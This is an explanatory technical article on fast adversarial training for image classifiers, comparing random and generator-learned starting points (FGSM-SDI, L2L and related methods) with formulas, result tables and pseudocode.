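# Generator networks that choose the starting point in fast adversarial training, and what they cost

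## Fast adversarial training and why the starting point matters

Fast adversarial training is a way to make an image classifier resistant to small, malicious changes in its input. The classifier, a neural network that assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes, learns from attacked images. Each attack takes a single step, so the training needs about twice as much computation as ordinary training. The single step sometimes fails abruptly, and its success depends on where it starts. Most methods start from random noise. In *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2021) instead trained a generator, a second and much smaller network, to choose a starting point for each image. Their method is called FGSM-SDI.

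### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. The alteration can be too small to see. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed a photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, and the image classifier GoogLeNet put it in a different class. They traced the effect to the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks. In a linear model with *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by ε*mn*. Even when ε is tiny, the change in output grows with the number of inputs, and images have thousands of inputs.

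The perturbation budget, ε, is the most that an attacker may change any one pixel value. Most of the experiments below use CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8/255. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 brightness steps, so this budget allows a change of up to eight steps in either direction. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total, so the allowed perturbations fill a 3,072-dimensional cube centred on the original image.

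Adversarial training aims at a classifier that does well even on the worst perturbation in that cube. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

Here *x* is an image, *y* its correct class, θ the classifier's weights, δ the perturbation and ℓ the loss, a number that is high when the classifier is wrong. The condition under "max" is the budget. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current classifier, and the outer minimisation is training on the result. If the inner maximum is small for an image, the loss stays low under every perturbation within the budget. Finding the exact maximum is computationally intractable for networks of useful size, so every practical method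 approximates it. The methods differ mainly in how much computation they use.

### One step or many

The cheapest common approximation is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues derived by treating the loss as linear. Let *g* be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. For a small perturbation, the loss rises by roughly the sum of *g*ᵢδᵢ over all pixel values *i*. The budget limits each δᵢ separately, so the largest sum comes from setting δᵢ to +ε wherever *g*ᵢ is positive and to −ε wherever it is negative:

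$$\delta_{\text{FGSM}} = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(x, y; \theta)\big)$$

If a pixel has the value 100/255 and its gradient is +0.003, FGSM uses only the gradient's sign and adds the full 8/255, which gives 108/255. A gradient of +3 would give the same result, and a gradient of −0.003 would give 92/255.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several smaller signed steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

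$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big[\delta_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(x+\delta_t, y; \theta)\big)\big]$$

The step size is α, and Π clips every entry back into the budget. With ten steps, the attack is called PGD-10. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, used steps of 2/255. If the same pixel starts at 100/255, it climbs through 102, 104 and 106 to 108 while its gradient stays positive. A fifth positive step would take it to 110, but Π clips it back to 108. The attack also moves the other 3,071 values, which can reverse the gradient at this one. If the gradient is negative for the remaining five steps, the pixel ends at 98/255, ten levels below where FGSM put it.

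PGD takes a lot of compute because it calculates a gradient at every step. A convenient unit of compute is the classifier pass, which is one forward and one backward run through the classifier. Ordinary training needs one pass per batch of images, to update the weights. Adversarial training needs an additional pass for every attack gradient.

| Training method | Passes for the attack | Passes for the weight update | Total per batch |
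|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| FGSM training | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Two-step PGD training | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| PGD-10 training | 10 | 1 | 11 |

Measured times follow this count fairly closely. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports that an epoch (one run through the training images) took 25.36 seconds with FGSM and 104.94 seconds with seven-step PGD. The ratio is 4.1, compared with the 4 expected from the pass count. Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common mid-sized classifier, for 110 epochs, which took 51 minutes with a single-step attack and 265 minutes with PGD-10. That ratio is 5.2, compared with an expected 5.5.

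### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training can cut training time by half or three quarters, but for years most researchers thought it was unreliable because the resulting classifiers resisted FGSM attacks but not PGD attacks. Wong and colleagues found that the classifier first gains real robustness. Then, within an epoch or two, its accuracy under PGD drops to zero, even on the training images. They named this catastrophic overfitting, meaning that the classifier has fitted the single-step attack and lost its resistance to every stronger one. Their plain FGSM run on CIFAR-10 ended with 85.18% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.00% under PGD.

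Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded one such collapse at around epoch 23. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM, the training attack, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Someone who tracked only FGSM accuracy would therefore mistake the collapse for an improvement. To detect collapses, Wong and colleagues ran five PGD steps on a single batch of training images and stopped training when the accuracy suddenly dropped. With this early stopping, the failed configuration reached 38.86% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was reduced to 71.14%.

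Robust overfitting is a different and slower failure than catastrophic overfitting. Rice and colleagues observed it in PGD training, where the attack is strong throughout. On CIFAR-10, their classifier reached 56.8% accuracy on test images under PGD-10 shortly after the first learning rate cut, then declined to 48.6% by the end of training, even though its loss on attacked training images kept falling. The classifier fails to generalise from training images to test images under the same attack, so a check on training data cannot detect robust overfitting. Catastrophic overfitting is a failure to generalise from a weak attack to a strong one, and it appears immediately on the training data.

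A single method can suffer from both catastrophic and robust overfitting. When Rice and colleagues trained with FGSM on a long schedule, a step of 10/255 led to catastrophic overfitting. A step of 7/255 avoided it, but robust overfitting still lowered the classifier's robust accuracy from 46.3% to 40.2%. The two failures may be related, since *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) links both to the loss of features that several classes share. In practice they need separate remedies, and a better starting point addresses catastrophic overfitting.

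### The random start

Wong and colleagues came to the starting point by way of an earlier method, "free" adversarial training, which reuses each batch several times and carries the perturbation over from one update to the next. Free training produced robust classifiers and FGSM training did not, although the two were otherwise much alike. The perturbation carried over from an earlier batch has no obvious relevance to a new one. They suspected that its only merit was to be different from zero, and they replaced it with noise. The result, usually called FGSM-RS, is:

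$$\delta_{\text{FGSM-RS}} = \Pi_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big[\eta + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(x+\eta, y; \theta)\big)\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{U}(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon)^d,\quad \alpha = 1.25\,\varepsilon$$

The starting point η contains a separate uniform random number for each of the *d* pixel values. With ε = 8/255, the step α is 10/255. Suppose the pixel at 100/255 has a starting offset of −5/255 and a positive gradient. It moves to 95/255 and then to 105/255, which is within the budget. An offset of +3/255 would take it to 113/255, and clipping would bring it back to 108/255. The noise requires no extra pass, because the gradient is computed at *x* + η instead of at *x*.

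The random start was meant to add variety. From a start at zero, FGSM leaves each pixel value either unchanged or shifted by exactly ε, so the classifier can become robust at those few values and stay fragile in between. Noise fills in the values between, to an extent that depends on the step size. For a uniform start and a positive gradient, a step of ε moves half of the pixel values to the edge of the budget, a step of 1.25ε moves 62.5%, and a step of 2ε moves all of them. Wong and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 44.01% with a step of ε and 46.06% with 1.25ε. With 2ε, which removes the variety, the collapse returned and robust accuracy was 0.00%. Starting from the previous batch's perturbation gave 42.37%, which supports their suspicion that almost any non-zero start would help. Seven-step PGD on a similarly accelerated schedule reached 50.69%, but took 69 minutes compared with 12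 for FGSM.

FGSM-RS delays the collapse but doesn't rule it out. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the random start raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255 in their 30-epoch runs, but at 10/255, accuracy under PGD was again 0%. They also dispute that the noise is useful because of its variety. The long run of Rice and colleagues failed at the usual budget of 8/255 despite a random start, with a step of 10/255.

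### Why the place where the step begins matters

FGSM solves the inner maximisation exactly if the loss is linear across the whole budget, because the gradient is then the same everywhere in the cube and computing it once is enough. Where the loss surface curves, the gradient at the image describes the loss only nearby, and a full-length step can overshoot points where the loss is higher.

A toy example with one pixel shows why the starting point matters. In this example, changing the pixel by *u* brightness levels changes the loss by 8*u* − *u*², in arbitrary units. The loss is highest at *u* = 4, with a gain of 16. At *u* = 0 the slope is positive, so FGSM moves the full eight levels to *u* = 8, where the gain is back to 0. Two PGD steps of two levels each reach the peak and stay there. A single eight-level step also reaches the peak if it starts from *u* = −4, where the slope is still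 positive. If it starts from *u* = 6, the slope is negative and the step ends at *u* = −2, where the loss is 20 units lower than on the unaltered image. Random noise can therefore produce a start that makes one step as effective as several, or one that gives a worse result than starting from the unaltered image.

The starting point therefore affects both where the attack computes its gradient and where its step lands. Where the loss is almost linear, the gradient's signs hardly vary, so only the second effect remains. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how linear the loss is by taking the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. A cosine of 1 means that the two gradients point the same way, and 0 means that they are unrelated. In their FGSM run, the cosine fell from about 0.95 before the collapse to 0.05 after it, in less than an epoch.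 Until then, the loss under PGD had never exceeded the loss under FGSM by more than 5%, so FGSM's single step had been almost as strong an attack as PGD.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, report that around the collapse, the classifier's decision boundary begins to wrap around both the original image and its FGSM version, with a strongly curved region between them. The classifier misclassifies points in that region, and PGD finds them. One collapsed classifier did well against FGSM perturbations of 6/255 but badly against smaller ones of 2/255. They add that the mechanism behind the collapse is still not fully understood. Jia, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW*, argue that if the first point lies in a more useful part of the loss surface, one step is more likely to reach high loss, and training on these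 stronger examples prevents the collapse. This geometric argument is plausible, but experiments are needed to tell whether a particular start has this effect in a network with millions of weights.

Starting points come in three main kinds. A random start, as in FGSM-RS, is noise that doesn't depend on the image. A prior-guided start reuses perturbations stored from earlier batches or epochs of the training run. A learned start comes from a generator. In FGSM-SDI, the generator computes it from the image and the signs of the image's gradient. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) still describes a trained classifier's robustness as heavily dependent on the attack's initial point.

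### How researchers measure robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under attack, and it means less when the attack is weak. Papers on fast adversarial training usually report robust accuracy under several attacks. PGD-10 takes little enough compute to run throughout training, while PGD-50 takes fifty steps and normally finds a few more errors. Some papers also repeat PGD from several random points, as Wong and colleagues did with ten restarts of fifty steps, so "PGD accuracy" can mean different things in different papers.

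PGD has some weaknesses that more steps do not fix. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two of them, the fixed step size and the usual cross-entropy loss. When a classifier gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of this loss can round to zero, and the attack stalls even though adversarial examples exist. They demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence, where dividing the network's raw outputs by a constant made PGD far more effective without changing any of the network's decisions.

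Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with cross-entropy and one with a loss that is insensitive to the scale of the outputs. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers and in nearly every case found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported. For 13 classifiers, the drop was more than ten percentage points. Accuracy under AutoAttack is therefore the better figure to use when two methods are close.

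It also matters which saved version of the classifier the researchers test. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest PGD-10 accuracy during training, and the last checkpoint is the classifier at the end. The results of Jia and colleagues for two standard methods, with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, show how much can hang on this:

| Method and checkpoint | Clean (%) | PGD-10 (%) | PGD-50 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
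|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 training, best | 82.32 | 53.76 | 52.60 | 48.68 |
| PGD-10 training, last | 82.65 | 53.39 | 52.27 | 48.93 |
| FGSM-RS, best | 73.81 | 42.31 | 41.26 | 37.07 |
| FGSM-RS, last | 83.82 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

For PGD-10 training, the best and last checkpoints perform almost equally well, with the last slightly ahead under AutoAttack. For FGSM-RS, reporting only the best checkpoint hides a complete collapse later in the run. The collapse doesn't show in clean accuracy, which rises by ten points. The best checkpoint's score is also slightly inflated when researchers select it on the same test images they use for the final score. To show that a method prevents catastrophic overfitting, researchers need to show that the model is still robust at the last checkpoint.

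## Choosing what the generator sees and what it produces

A generator for adversarial training can produce either a finished perturbation or a starting point that an FGSM step then corrects. Its input can be the image, the image's gradient, the correct label, random noise or a mixture of these, and its size can also vary. Of these choices, the input has made the biggest difference in published experiments.

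### A finished perturbation or a starting point

If the generator produces the finished perturbation, the classifier trains on the image plus the generator's output, with no signed gradient step afterward. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes artificial images and another learns to tell them from real ones. Here, the classifier takes the place of the second network. Training adjusts the generator's weights to raise the classifier's loss and the classifier's weights to lower it.

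Lee, Han and Lee (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Trainer*, built an early version. Their generator receives only a gradient, Δ, which describes how the probability of the correct class changes with each pixel value. Lee and colleagues replaced FGSM's sign function with a network *G* and trained it to minimise

$$p_y\big(x+G(\Delta)\big) + c\,\|G(\Delta)\|_2^2$$

where *p*ᵧ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. The first term favours perturbations that fool the classifier, and the second favours small ones. No fixed budget applies. If *c* is too low, the perturbations become very large, and if it is too high, the generator outputs zeros, so users have to search for a workable value.

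To test the generator as an attack, Lee and colleagues froze an ordinary classifier with about 77% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and trained the generator against it. Small perturbations from the generator lowered accuracy more than one-step gradient attacks of the same size. A network can therefore turn one gradient into a stronger attack than the sign function does. They then trained both networks together, and the resulting classifier resisted one-step attacks better than an FGSM-trained one. That result is hard to interpret because a classifier with catastrophic overfitting also does well against one-step attacks.

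Hamm and Mehra (2017), in *Machine vs Machine*, tested whether robustness to gradient attacks carries over to generator attacks, and vice versa. Their attack network has three fully connected layers and receives the image and its correct label. They trained a classifier to resist FGSM on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With a budget of 0.2, for pixel values from −1 to 1, FGSM made this classifier misclassify 8.5% of test images. An attack network trained against the same classifier raised the error rate to 95.6%.

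Training against the attack network protected better against FGSM than the reverse. A classifier trained this way misclassified 1.0% of images under the attack network and 10.9% under FGSM. But on CIFAR-10, gradient attacks remained very effective against such classifiers, which is a serious weakness because a real attacker can use gradients.

Wang and Yu (2019), in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, found that a classifier robust to one generator may not be robust to another of the same design. They trained a classifier together with a generator that receives only the image, then froze the classifier and trained a new generator with the same architecture against it. The classifier's accuracy fell from 91.08% to 53.68%, while that of a PGD-trained classifier fell only from 75.30% to 71.26% in the same test. The jointly trained classifier had adapted to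 the perturbations used in its training, but much less to others that the same kind of generator can produce.

*Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2020; first released in 2018) treats the generator as a learned optimiser. Its method, L2L (short for "learning to learn"), replaces PGD, a hand-written procedure for raising the loss, with a network. PGD computes each image's perturbation separately. Jiang and colleagues see an advantage in using one network for all images, because it can learn structure that the perturbations share.

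Jang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) developed a related method, L2L-DA, in *Adversarial Defense via Learning to Generate Diverse Attacks*. Its generator receives random noise as well as the image and its gradient, so one image can yield many perturbations. The generator builds each perturbation recursively, and an extra loss term encourages variety.

*Robustness-via-Synthesis* (Baytaş and Deb, 2021) sought more variety with a generator that turns 640 random numbers into a perturbation without using the image, label or gradient. The generator learns to maximise the distance between the classifier's internal features for clean images and for attacked ones. The classifier's loss includes the same distance, so the classifier learns to reduce it.

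The table shows how the resulting classifiers performed on CIFAR-10. The L2L-DA figures come from Baytaş and Deb's comparison. CW is the Carlini–Wagner attack, an iterative attack that uses a different loss from standard PGD.

| Source | Generator's input | Clean (%) | PGD with 10 or 20 steps (%) | PGD-100 (%) | CW, 100 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Yu | Image | 91.08 | 44.28 (10 steps) | – | – |
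| Jiang and colleagues, one-step version | Image and gradient | 85.84 | 51.17 (20 steps) | 47.72 | 53.50 |
| Jiang and colleagues, two-step version | Image and gradient, twice | 85.35 | 54.32 (20 steps) | 52.12 | 57.07 |
| Jang and colleagues | Image, gradient and noise | 78.91 | 39.69 (10 steps) | 38.39 | 37.75 |
| Baytaş and Deb | Noise | 94.17 | 57.50 (20 steps) | 48.62 | 27.54 |

These rows can't be ranked fairly because the classifiers and training schedules differ. None of the figures comes from AutoAttack, so the true robustness could be lower in every row. The noise-only generator is the clearest example of short attacks overstating robustness. Its classifier's accuracy fell from 69.02% under seven PGD steps to 48.62% under a hundred, while that of the PGD-trained classifier in the same comparison fell only from 49.67% to 45.29%. Under CW, the noise-only method's accuracy was 27.54%,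 well below the 46.54% for PGD training.

The remaining robustness also didn't come from the generator alone. When Baytaş and Deb removed the feature distance from the classifier's loss and kept the generator unchanged, accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 57.50% to 24.55%.

FGSM-SDI gives the generator a smaller job. Jia and colleagues use its output only as a starting point, from which FGSM takes a step:

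$$\eta_g = \varepsilon \cdot g(x, s), \qquad \delta = \Pi_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big[\eta_g + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(x+\eta_g, y; \theta)\big)\big]$$

Here *g* is the generator, *x* is the image, and *s* is the sign of the loss gradient at the image. The second formula is the FGSM-RS formula with η_g in place of the random noise. Suppose the generator outputs −0.5 for a pixel with value 100/255. With a budget of 8/255, the starting offset is −4/255, which puts the pixel at 96/255. If the gradient there is positive and the step is 8/255, the pixel ends at 104/255.

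The FGSM step limits the damage that a bad generator can do. When the step size α is at least ε, the step is large enough to cancel any starting offset, so no pixel value can end up shifted against the step's direction. In the example, a positive gradient leads to a final offset between 0 and +8/255 whatever the generator outputs. The generator still controls how far each pixel value moves within that range and where the attack computes its second gradient. If the generator instead produces the finished perturbation, no FGSM step follows to correct it, so the classifier may train on a harmless perturbation.

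The safeguard depends on a correction that uses a second attack gradient, which can be misleading where the loss surface curves sharply. A generator that receives the image's gradient and outputs a finished perturbation needs only one attack gradient.

FGSM-SDI is a close relative of the two-step version of L2L. In that version, the generator first produces a perturbation δ₀ from the image and its gradient. It then runs again on the perturbed image:

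$$\delta = \Pi_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big[\delta_0 + g\big(x+\delta_0,\ \nabla_x\, \ell(x+\delta_0, y; \theta)\big)\big]$$

Two-step L2L and FGSM-SDI both compute one gradient at the image and another at a learned point. L2L passes the second gradient through the generator, while FGSM-SDI applies the sign function to it. FGSM-SDI can therefore be seen as two-step L2L with a fixed sign step in place of the generator's second run.

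A finished perturbation can still be a strong attack if the generator has good information. Jiang and colleagues' one-step classifier was 49.68% accurate against its own generator, close to its 47.72% accuracy against PGD with 100 steps. For the two-step version, the figures were 52.71% and 52.12%. The results above don't isolate the benefit of the FGSM correction, because the set-ups differ in several other ways. To isolate it, researchers would have to train the same classifier with the same generator inputs, with and without the correction.

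### Image, gradient, label or noise

In L2L, Jiang and colleagues compared generator inputs by training the same type of classifier, a large network called WRN-34-10, with different versions of the generator. They used a budget of 0.031, almost exactly 8/255, ran each method five times and reported the worst result. When the generator received only the image, the classifier reached 94.53% accuracy on clean images but only 0.01% under 20-step PGD. When the generator also received the gradient, accuracy under PGD rose to 51.17%. The two-step version reached 54.32%.

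Jiang and colleagues list 47.04% for PGD training, but they took this figure from earlier work. L2L's lead of four to seven points over PGD training on CIFAR-10 is therefore weaker evidence than the 51-point gap between their own runs. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of images in 100 classes, they trained the PGD classifier themselves. It reached 23.75% under 20-step PGD, compared with 28.67% for one-step L2L and 31.03% for two-step L2L.

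They also combined L2L with adversarial interpolation training, which changes the labels as well as the images. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 then rose to 79.20% under 100-step PGD. A jump this large needs a test with AutoAttack before anyone relies on it, especially since accuracy under CW was already lower, at 73.46%.

Jia and colleagues ran a similar comparison for FGSM-SDI, with ResNet-18 as the classifier. They trained it with three sets of generator inputs and tested both the best and the last checkpoint:

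| Generator's input | Checkpoint | Clean (%) | PGD-10 (%) | PGD-50 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | Best | 73.34 | 42.63 | 41.66 | 36.72 |
| Image only | Last | 89.64 | 21.34 | 7.59 | 0.00 |
| Signed gradient only | Best | 86.08 | 50.09 | 47.97 | 44.26 |
| Signed gradient only | Last | 86.08 | 50.09 | 47.97 | 44.26 |
| Image and signed gradient | Best | 84.86 | 53.73 | 52.18 | 48.52 |
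| Image and signed gradient | Last | 85.25 | 53.18 | 51.79 | 47.91 |

When the generator received only the image, its starting point was no better than random noise. The best image-only checkpoint reached 36.72% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 37.07% for FGSM-RS, and both methods' last checkpoints scored 0.00%. A short attack can miss this failure, since the last image-only checkpoint still had 21.34% accuracy under ten PGD steps and 7.59% under fifty.

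The two experiments agree even though the generators do different jobs and the classifiers are different networks. The likely reason is that an image does not contain the information a generator needs. The most damaging perturbation depends on the classifier's current weights and the correct label. A generator that receives only the image has to store a model of the classifier in its weights and infer the label from the image. The classifier changes with every update, so the stored model is always somewhat out of date. The classifier can then learn to resist the limited set of perturbations the generator produces while remaining vulnerable to others.

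The gradient supplies the missing information, because training computes it for each image from the classifier's current weights and the correct label. Jiang and colleagues similarly describe the gradient as the link between the two networks' training problems, and they found that training was unstable without it. Needing labels is not a problem at test time, because the generator is used only to train the classifier.

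The image-only versions failed in different ways, which fits this explanation. The image-only L2L classifier ended with almost no robustness because its training attack didn't use the current gradient. FGSM-SDI still used the gradient in its final FGSM step, so its image-only version gained some robustness before it collapsed.

Wang and Yu provide the main evidence that the image alone can be enough. The classifier trained with their image-only generator had 44.28% accuracy under ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10, slightly above the 41.16% they got with PGD training. Its clean accuracy was far higher, at 91.08% compared with 75.30%. They updated the generator five times on every batch to stop the classifier from overpowering it, and added a term to the classifier's loss that stabilises the joint training. The gradient may be less necessary when the generator keeps pace with the classifier.

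The generator method lost its advantage over PGD training when Wang and Yu used a classifier with ten times as many filters in each layer. PGD training then reached 60.15% and the generator method 49.55%. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the generator method's accuracy was 91.51% under FGSM but only 37.97% under PGD. Wang and Yu were mainly interested in attackers who cannot see the classifier's weights. Against PGD perturbations computed on a separately trained ordinary classifier, their method kept 79.48% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 74.23% for PGD training.

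In further CIFAR-10 runs, Wang and Yu varied what the generator received. Accuracy under PGD was 33.38% with the image, 35.16% with random noise and 37.70% with only the label. Once trained, a label-only generator can output just ten perturbations, one for each class. It still did slightly better than the generator that received the image, which suggests that the image contributed little. The image-only result in these runs was also about 11 points below the one in the main experiment. Wang and Yu concluded that training details, such as step sizes and the number of updates, mattered more than the generator's architecture. Their results qualify the finding from L2L and FGSM-SDI, but they don't show that generators make good use of an image on its own.

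The image helps when the generator also has the gradient. In FGSM-SDI, giving the generator the image as well as the signed gradient raised final accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.26% to 47.91%. Without the image, the method did about as well as two-step PGD training, which needs no generator. Jia and colleagues explain that the image shows the position on the loss surface, while the signed gradient shows roughly which direction raises the loss. This is reasonable, but the experiment shows only that both inputs help, and the table doesn't include the spread across repeated runs.

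Designers also have to choose the form of the gradient. L2L uses the raw gradient of the loss, and FGSM-SDI uses only its signs. Raw gradients show which pixels affect the loss most, but their size can vary greatly from image to image. Using only the signs removes this variation in scale, but also the information about which pixels matter most. Lee and colleagues used the gradient of the correct class's probability, which equals the loss gradient multiplied by −*p*ᵧ. Its signs are the reverse of the loss gradient's, so the choice between these two gradients hardly matters for a generator that receives only signs. L2L and FGSM-SDI differ in too many other respects to show whether raw gradients or signs work better.

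Leaving the gradient out of the generator's input saves a classifier pass. Wang and Yu point out that it also simplifies the mathematics of joint training, because the input then doesn't depend on the classifier's weights. Baytaş and Deb worry that a generator tied to one image or its gradient will settle on a narrow set of perturbations. So far, though, the designs without a gradient have either collapsed or not been tested under AutoAttack.

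### How large the generator needs to be

The FGSM-SDI generator is a small convolutional network. A convolution slides a set of small filters across the image and computes each output value from a patch of neighbouring values. The image and its signed gradient have three colour channels each, so together they form an input with six channels. The output has three channels, one offset for each colour value. L2L's generator has the same general plan but more layers and wider ones:

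| Part | FGSM-SDI generator | L2L generator |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 6 channels | 6 channels |
| First layer | 3×3 convolution, 64 filters | 3×3 convolution, 64 filters |
| Middle | One residual block with 64 filters | Three residual blocks with 128, 256 and 128 filters |
| Last layer | 3×3 convolution, 3 output channels | 3×3 convolution, 3 output channels, then tanh |
| Approximate number of weights | 79,000 | 1.6 million |

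A residual block is a short stack of convolutions whose input is added back to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train. The weight counts assume two 3×3 convolutions per block. In both generators, the first convolution is followed by batch normalisation, which rescales values across a batch, and the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero. FGSM-SDI also applies batch normalisation after the last convolution.

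By this count, L2L's generator is about twenty times as large as FGSM-SDI's, possibly because it has to produce the whole perturbation, while in FGSM-SDI the FGSM step produces part of it. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so FGSM-SDI's generator adds less than 1% to the number of weights being trained.

A generator's number of weights is a poor measure of how much computation it needs. The FGSM-SDI generator keeps the full resolution of 32 by 32 pixels in every layer and applies each weight at all 1,024 positions. This takes about 81 million multiplications per image, roughly a seventh of what ResNet-18 needs for a forward pass. The noise-only generator of Baytaş and Deb has about 2.7 million weights but needs only about 8 million multiplications, because nearly all its weights are in a fully connected layer that uses each weight once.

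Lower resolution would reduce the computation an image-based generator requires, but it can discard information needed to compute the perturbation. Jiang and colleagues tried a slimmer generator that shrinks the image partway through and enlarges it at the end. This made training less stable. They steadied it with a skip connection, which passes the original input directly to the last layer, but the overall results were still worse than with the original generator. For the one-step version, accuracy under 20-step PGD rose slightly to 53.02%, but accuracy under CW fell from 53.50% to 42.72%. For the two-step version, accuracy under PGD fell from 54.32% to 46.12%, and clean accuracy dropped by ten points to 75.36%.

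Extra width doesn't necessarily help either. Wang and Yu compared image-only generators with 8 and 64 filters in their first layer. Against a fixed, undefended classifier, the wide generator cut accuracy to 6.08% and the narrow one to 31.07%. But when they trained each generator together with a classifier, the two classifiers were almost equally robust, with 33.38% accuracy under PGD for the wide generator and 33.56% for the narrow one. Strength against a fixed classifier is therefore not a reliable way to choose a generator for training. These tests used neither gradient inputs nor an FGSM correction, so they don't establish the best size for FGSM-SDI.

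The generator's output must also stay within the budget. In FGSM-SDI, the generator's values should lie between −1 and 1, and are multiplied by ε to give offsets between −ε and +ε. The published list of layers ends with batch normalisation, which doesn't enforce that range, so anyone rebuilding the network from it needs to add a limit. L2L and Wang and Yu use tanh, a smooth function whose values always lie between −1 and 1.

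Baytaş and Deb clipped the generator's output at the budget instead of using tanh, because they found that tanh pushed most values to exactly −1 or 1, which reduced variety. The same problem could affect a learned start. If every offset is −ε or +ε and the FGSM step has length ε, each pixel value ends unchanged or at the edge of the budget, and training loses the variety that a random start was meant to add. Plotting a histogram of the generator's outputs during training can check for this and takes little compute.

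## Training the generator and the classifier together

FGSM-SDI trains the generator and the classifier together on a single loss. It updates the classifier's weights to lower the loss on attacked images, and periodically updates the generator's weights to raise it.

### One iteration

For each batch of images, Jia and colleagues build an attack and then update the classifier on the result:

1. Run the unaltered images through the classifier and record the sign of the loss gradient at every pixel value.
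2. Feed the images and the signs to the generator. Its output, multiplied by ε, is the starting point.
3. Add the starting point to the images and compute the loss gradient again at the shifted images.
4. Take a step of size α from the starting point along the signs of this new gradient, and clip every value to the budget.
5. Update the classifier's weights to lower its loss on the attacked images.

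Every *k*-th batch also includes a generator update right after step 1. Steps 2 to 4 produce a set of attacked images, and the generator's weights move in the direction that raises the loss on those images. Steps 2 to 4 then run again with the new generator weights, so the classifier trains on the revised attack. Both runs use the signs from step 1, because the classifier hasn't changed in between.

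In pseudocode, with θ for the classifier's weights and φ for the generator's:

```
for each epoch:
    for batch number i = 1, 2, 3, ...:
        s = sign(gradient of loss(x, y; θ) with respect to x)

        if i is a multiple of k:
            start = ε * generator(x, s; φ)
            r     = sign(gradient of loss(x + start, y; θ) with respect to x)
            δ     = clip(start + α * r, -ε, ε)
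            φ     = φ + generator_rate * gradient of loss(x + δ, y; θ) with respect to φ

        start = ε * generator(x, s; φ)
        r     = sign(gradient of loss(x + start, y; θ) with respect to x)
        δ     = clip(start + α * r, -ε, ε)
        θ     = θ - classifier_rate * gradient of loss(x + δ, y; θ) with respect to θ
```

The published algorithm writes **w** for the classifier's weights and θ for the generator's, but the line that updates the generator misprints the classifier's weights as θ. Taken literally, that line would run the classifier with the generator's weights, which is impossible because the two networks have different shapes. The objective that Jia and colleagues derive has **w** in the same place. The generator update should use the current classifier's loss and leave the classifier's weights unchanged.

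### The joint objective

Written with the same letters as the pseudocode, the objective is:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\varphi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(x+\delta_\varphi(x,y),\,y;\,\theta\big)\Big]$$

Here δ_φ is the clipped perturbation from step 4, which depends on the generator's weights through the starting point. The original min-max problem of adversarial training maximises the loss separately for each image, over all perturbations in the budget. FGSM-SDI instead maximises over the generator's weights, using the same weights for every image.

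Since clipping keeps δ_φ within the budget, the generator can never reach a higher loss than the true worst case:

$$\max_{\varphi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(x+\delta_\varphi,\,y;\,\theta)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big]$$

As in FGSM and PGD training, the classifier therefore trains on a lower bound of the worst-case loss. A low training loss can mean that the classifier is robust or that the attack is weak. A generator is useful to the extent that it brings this bound closer to the worst-case loss without many more gradient computations.

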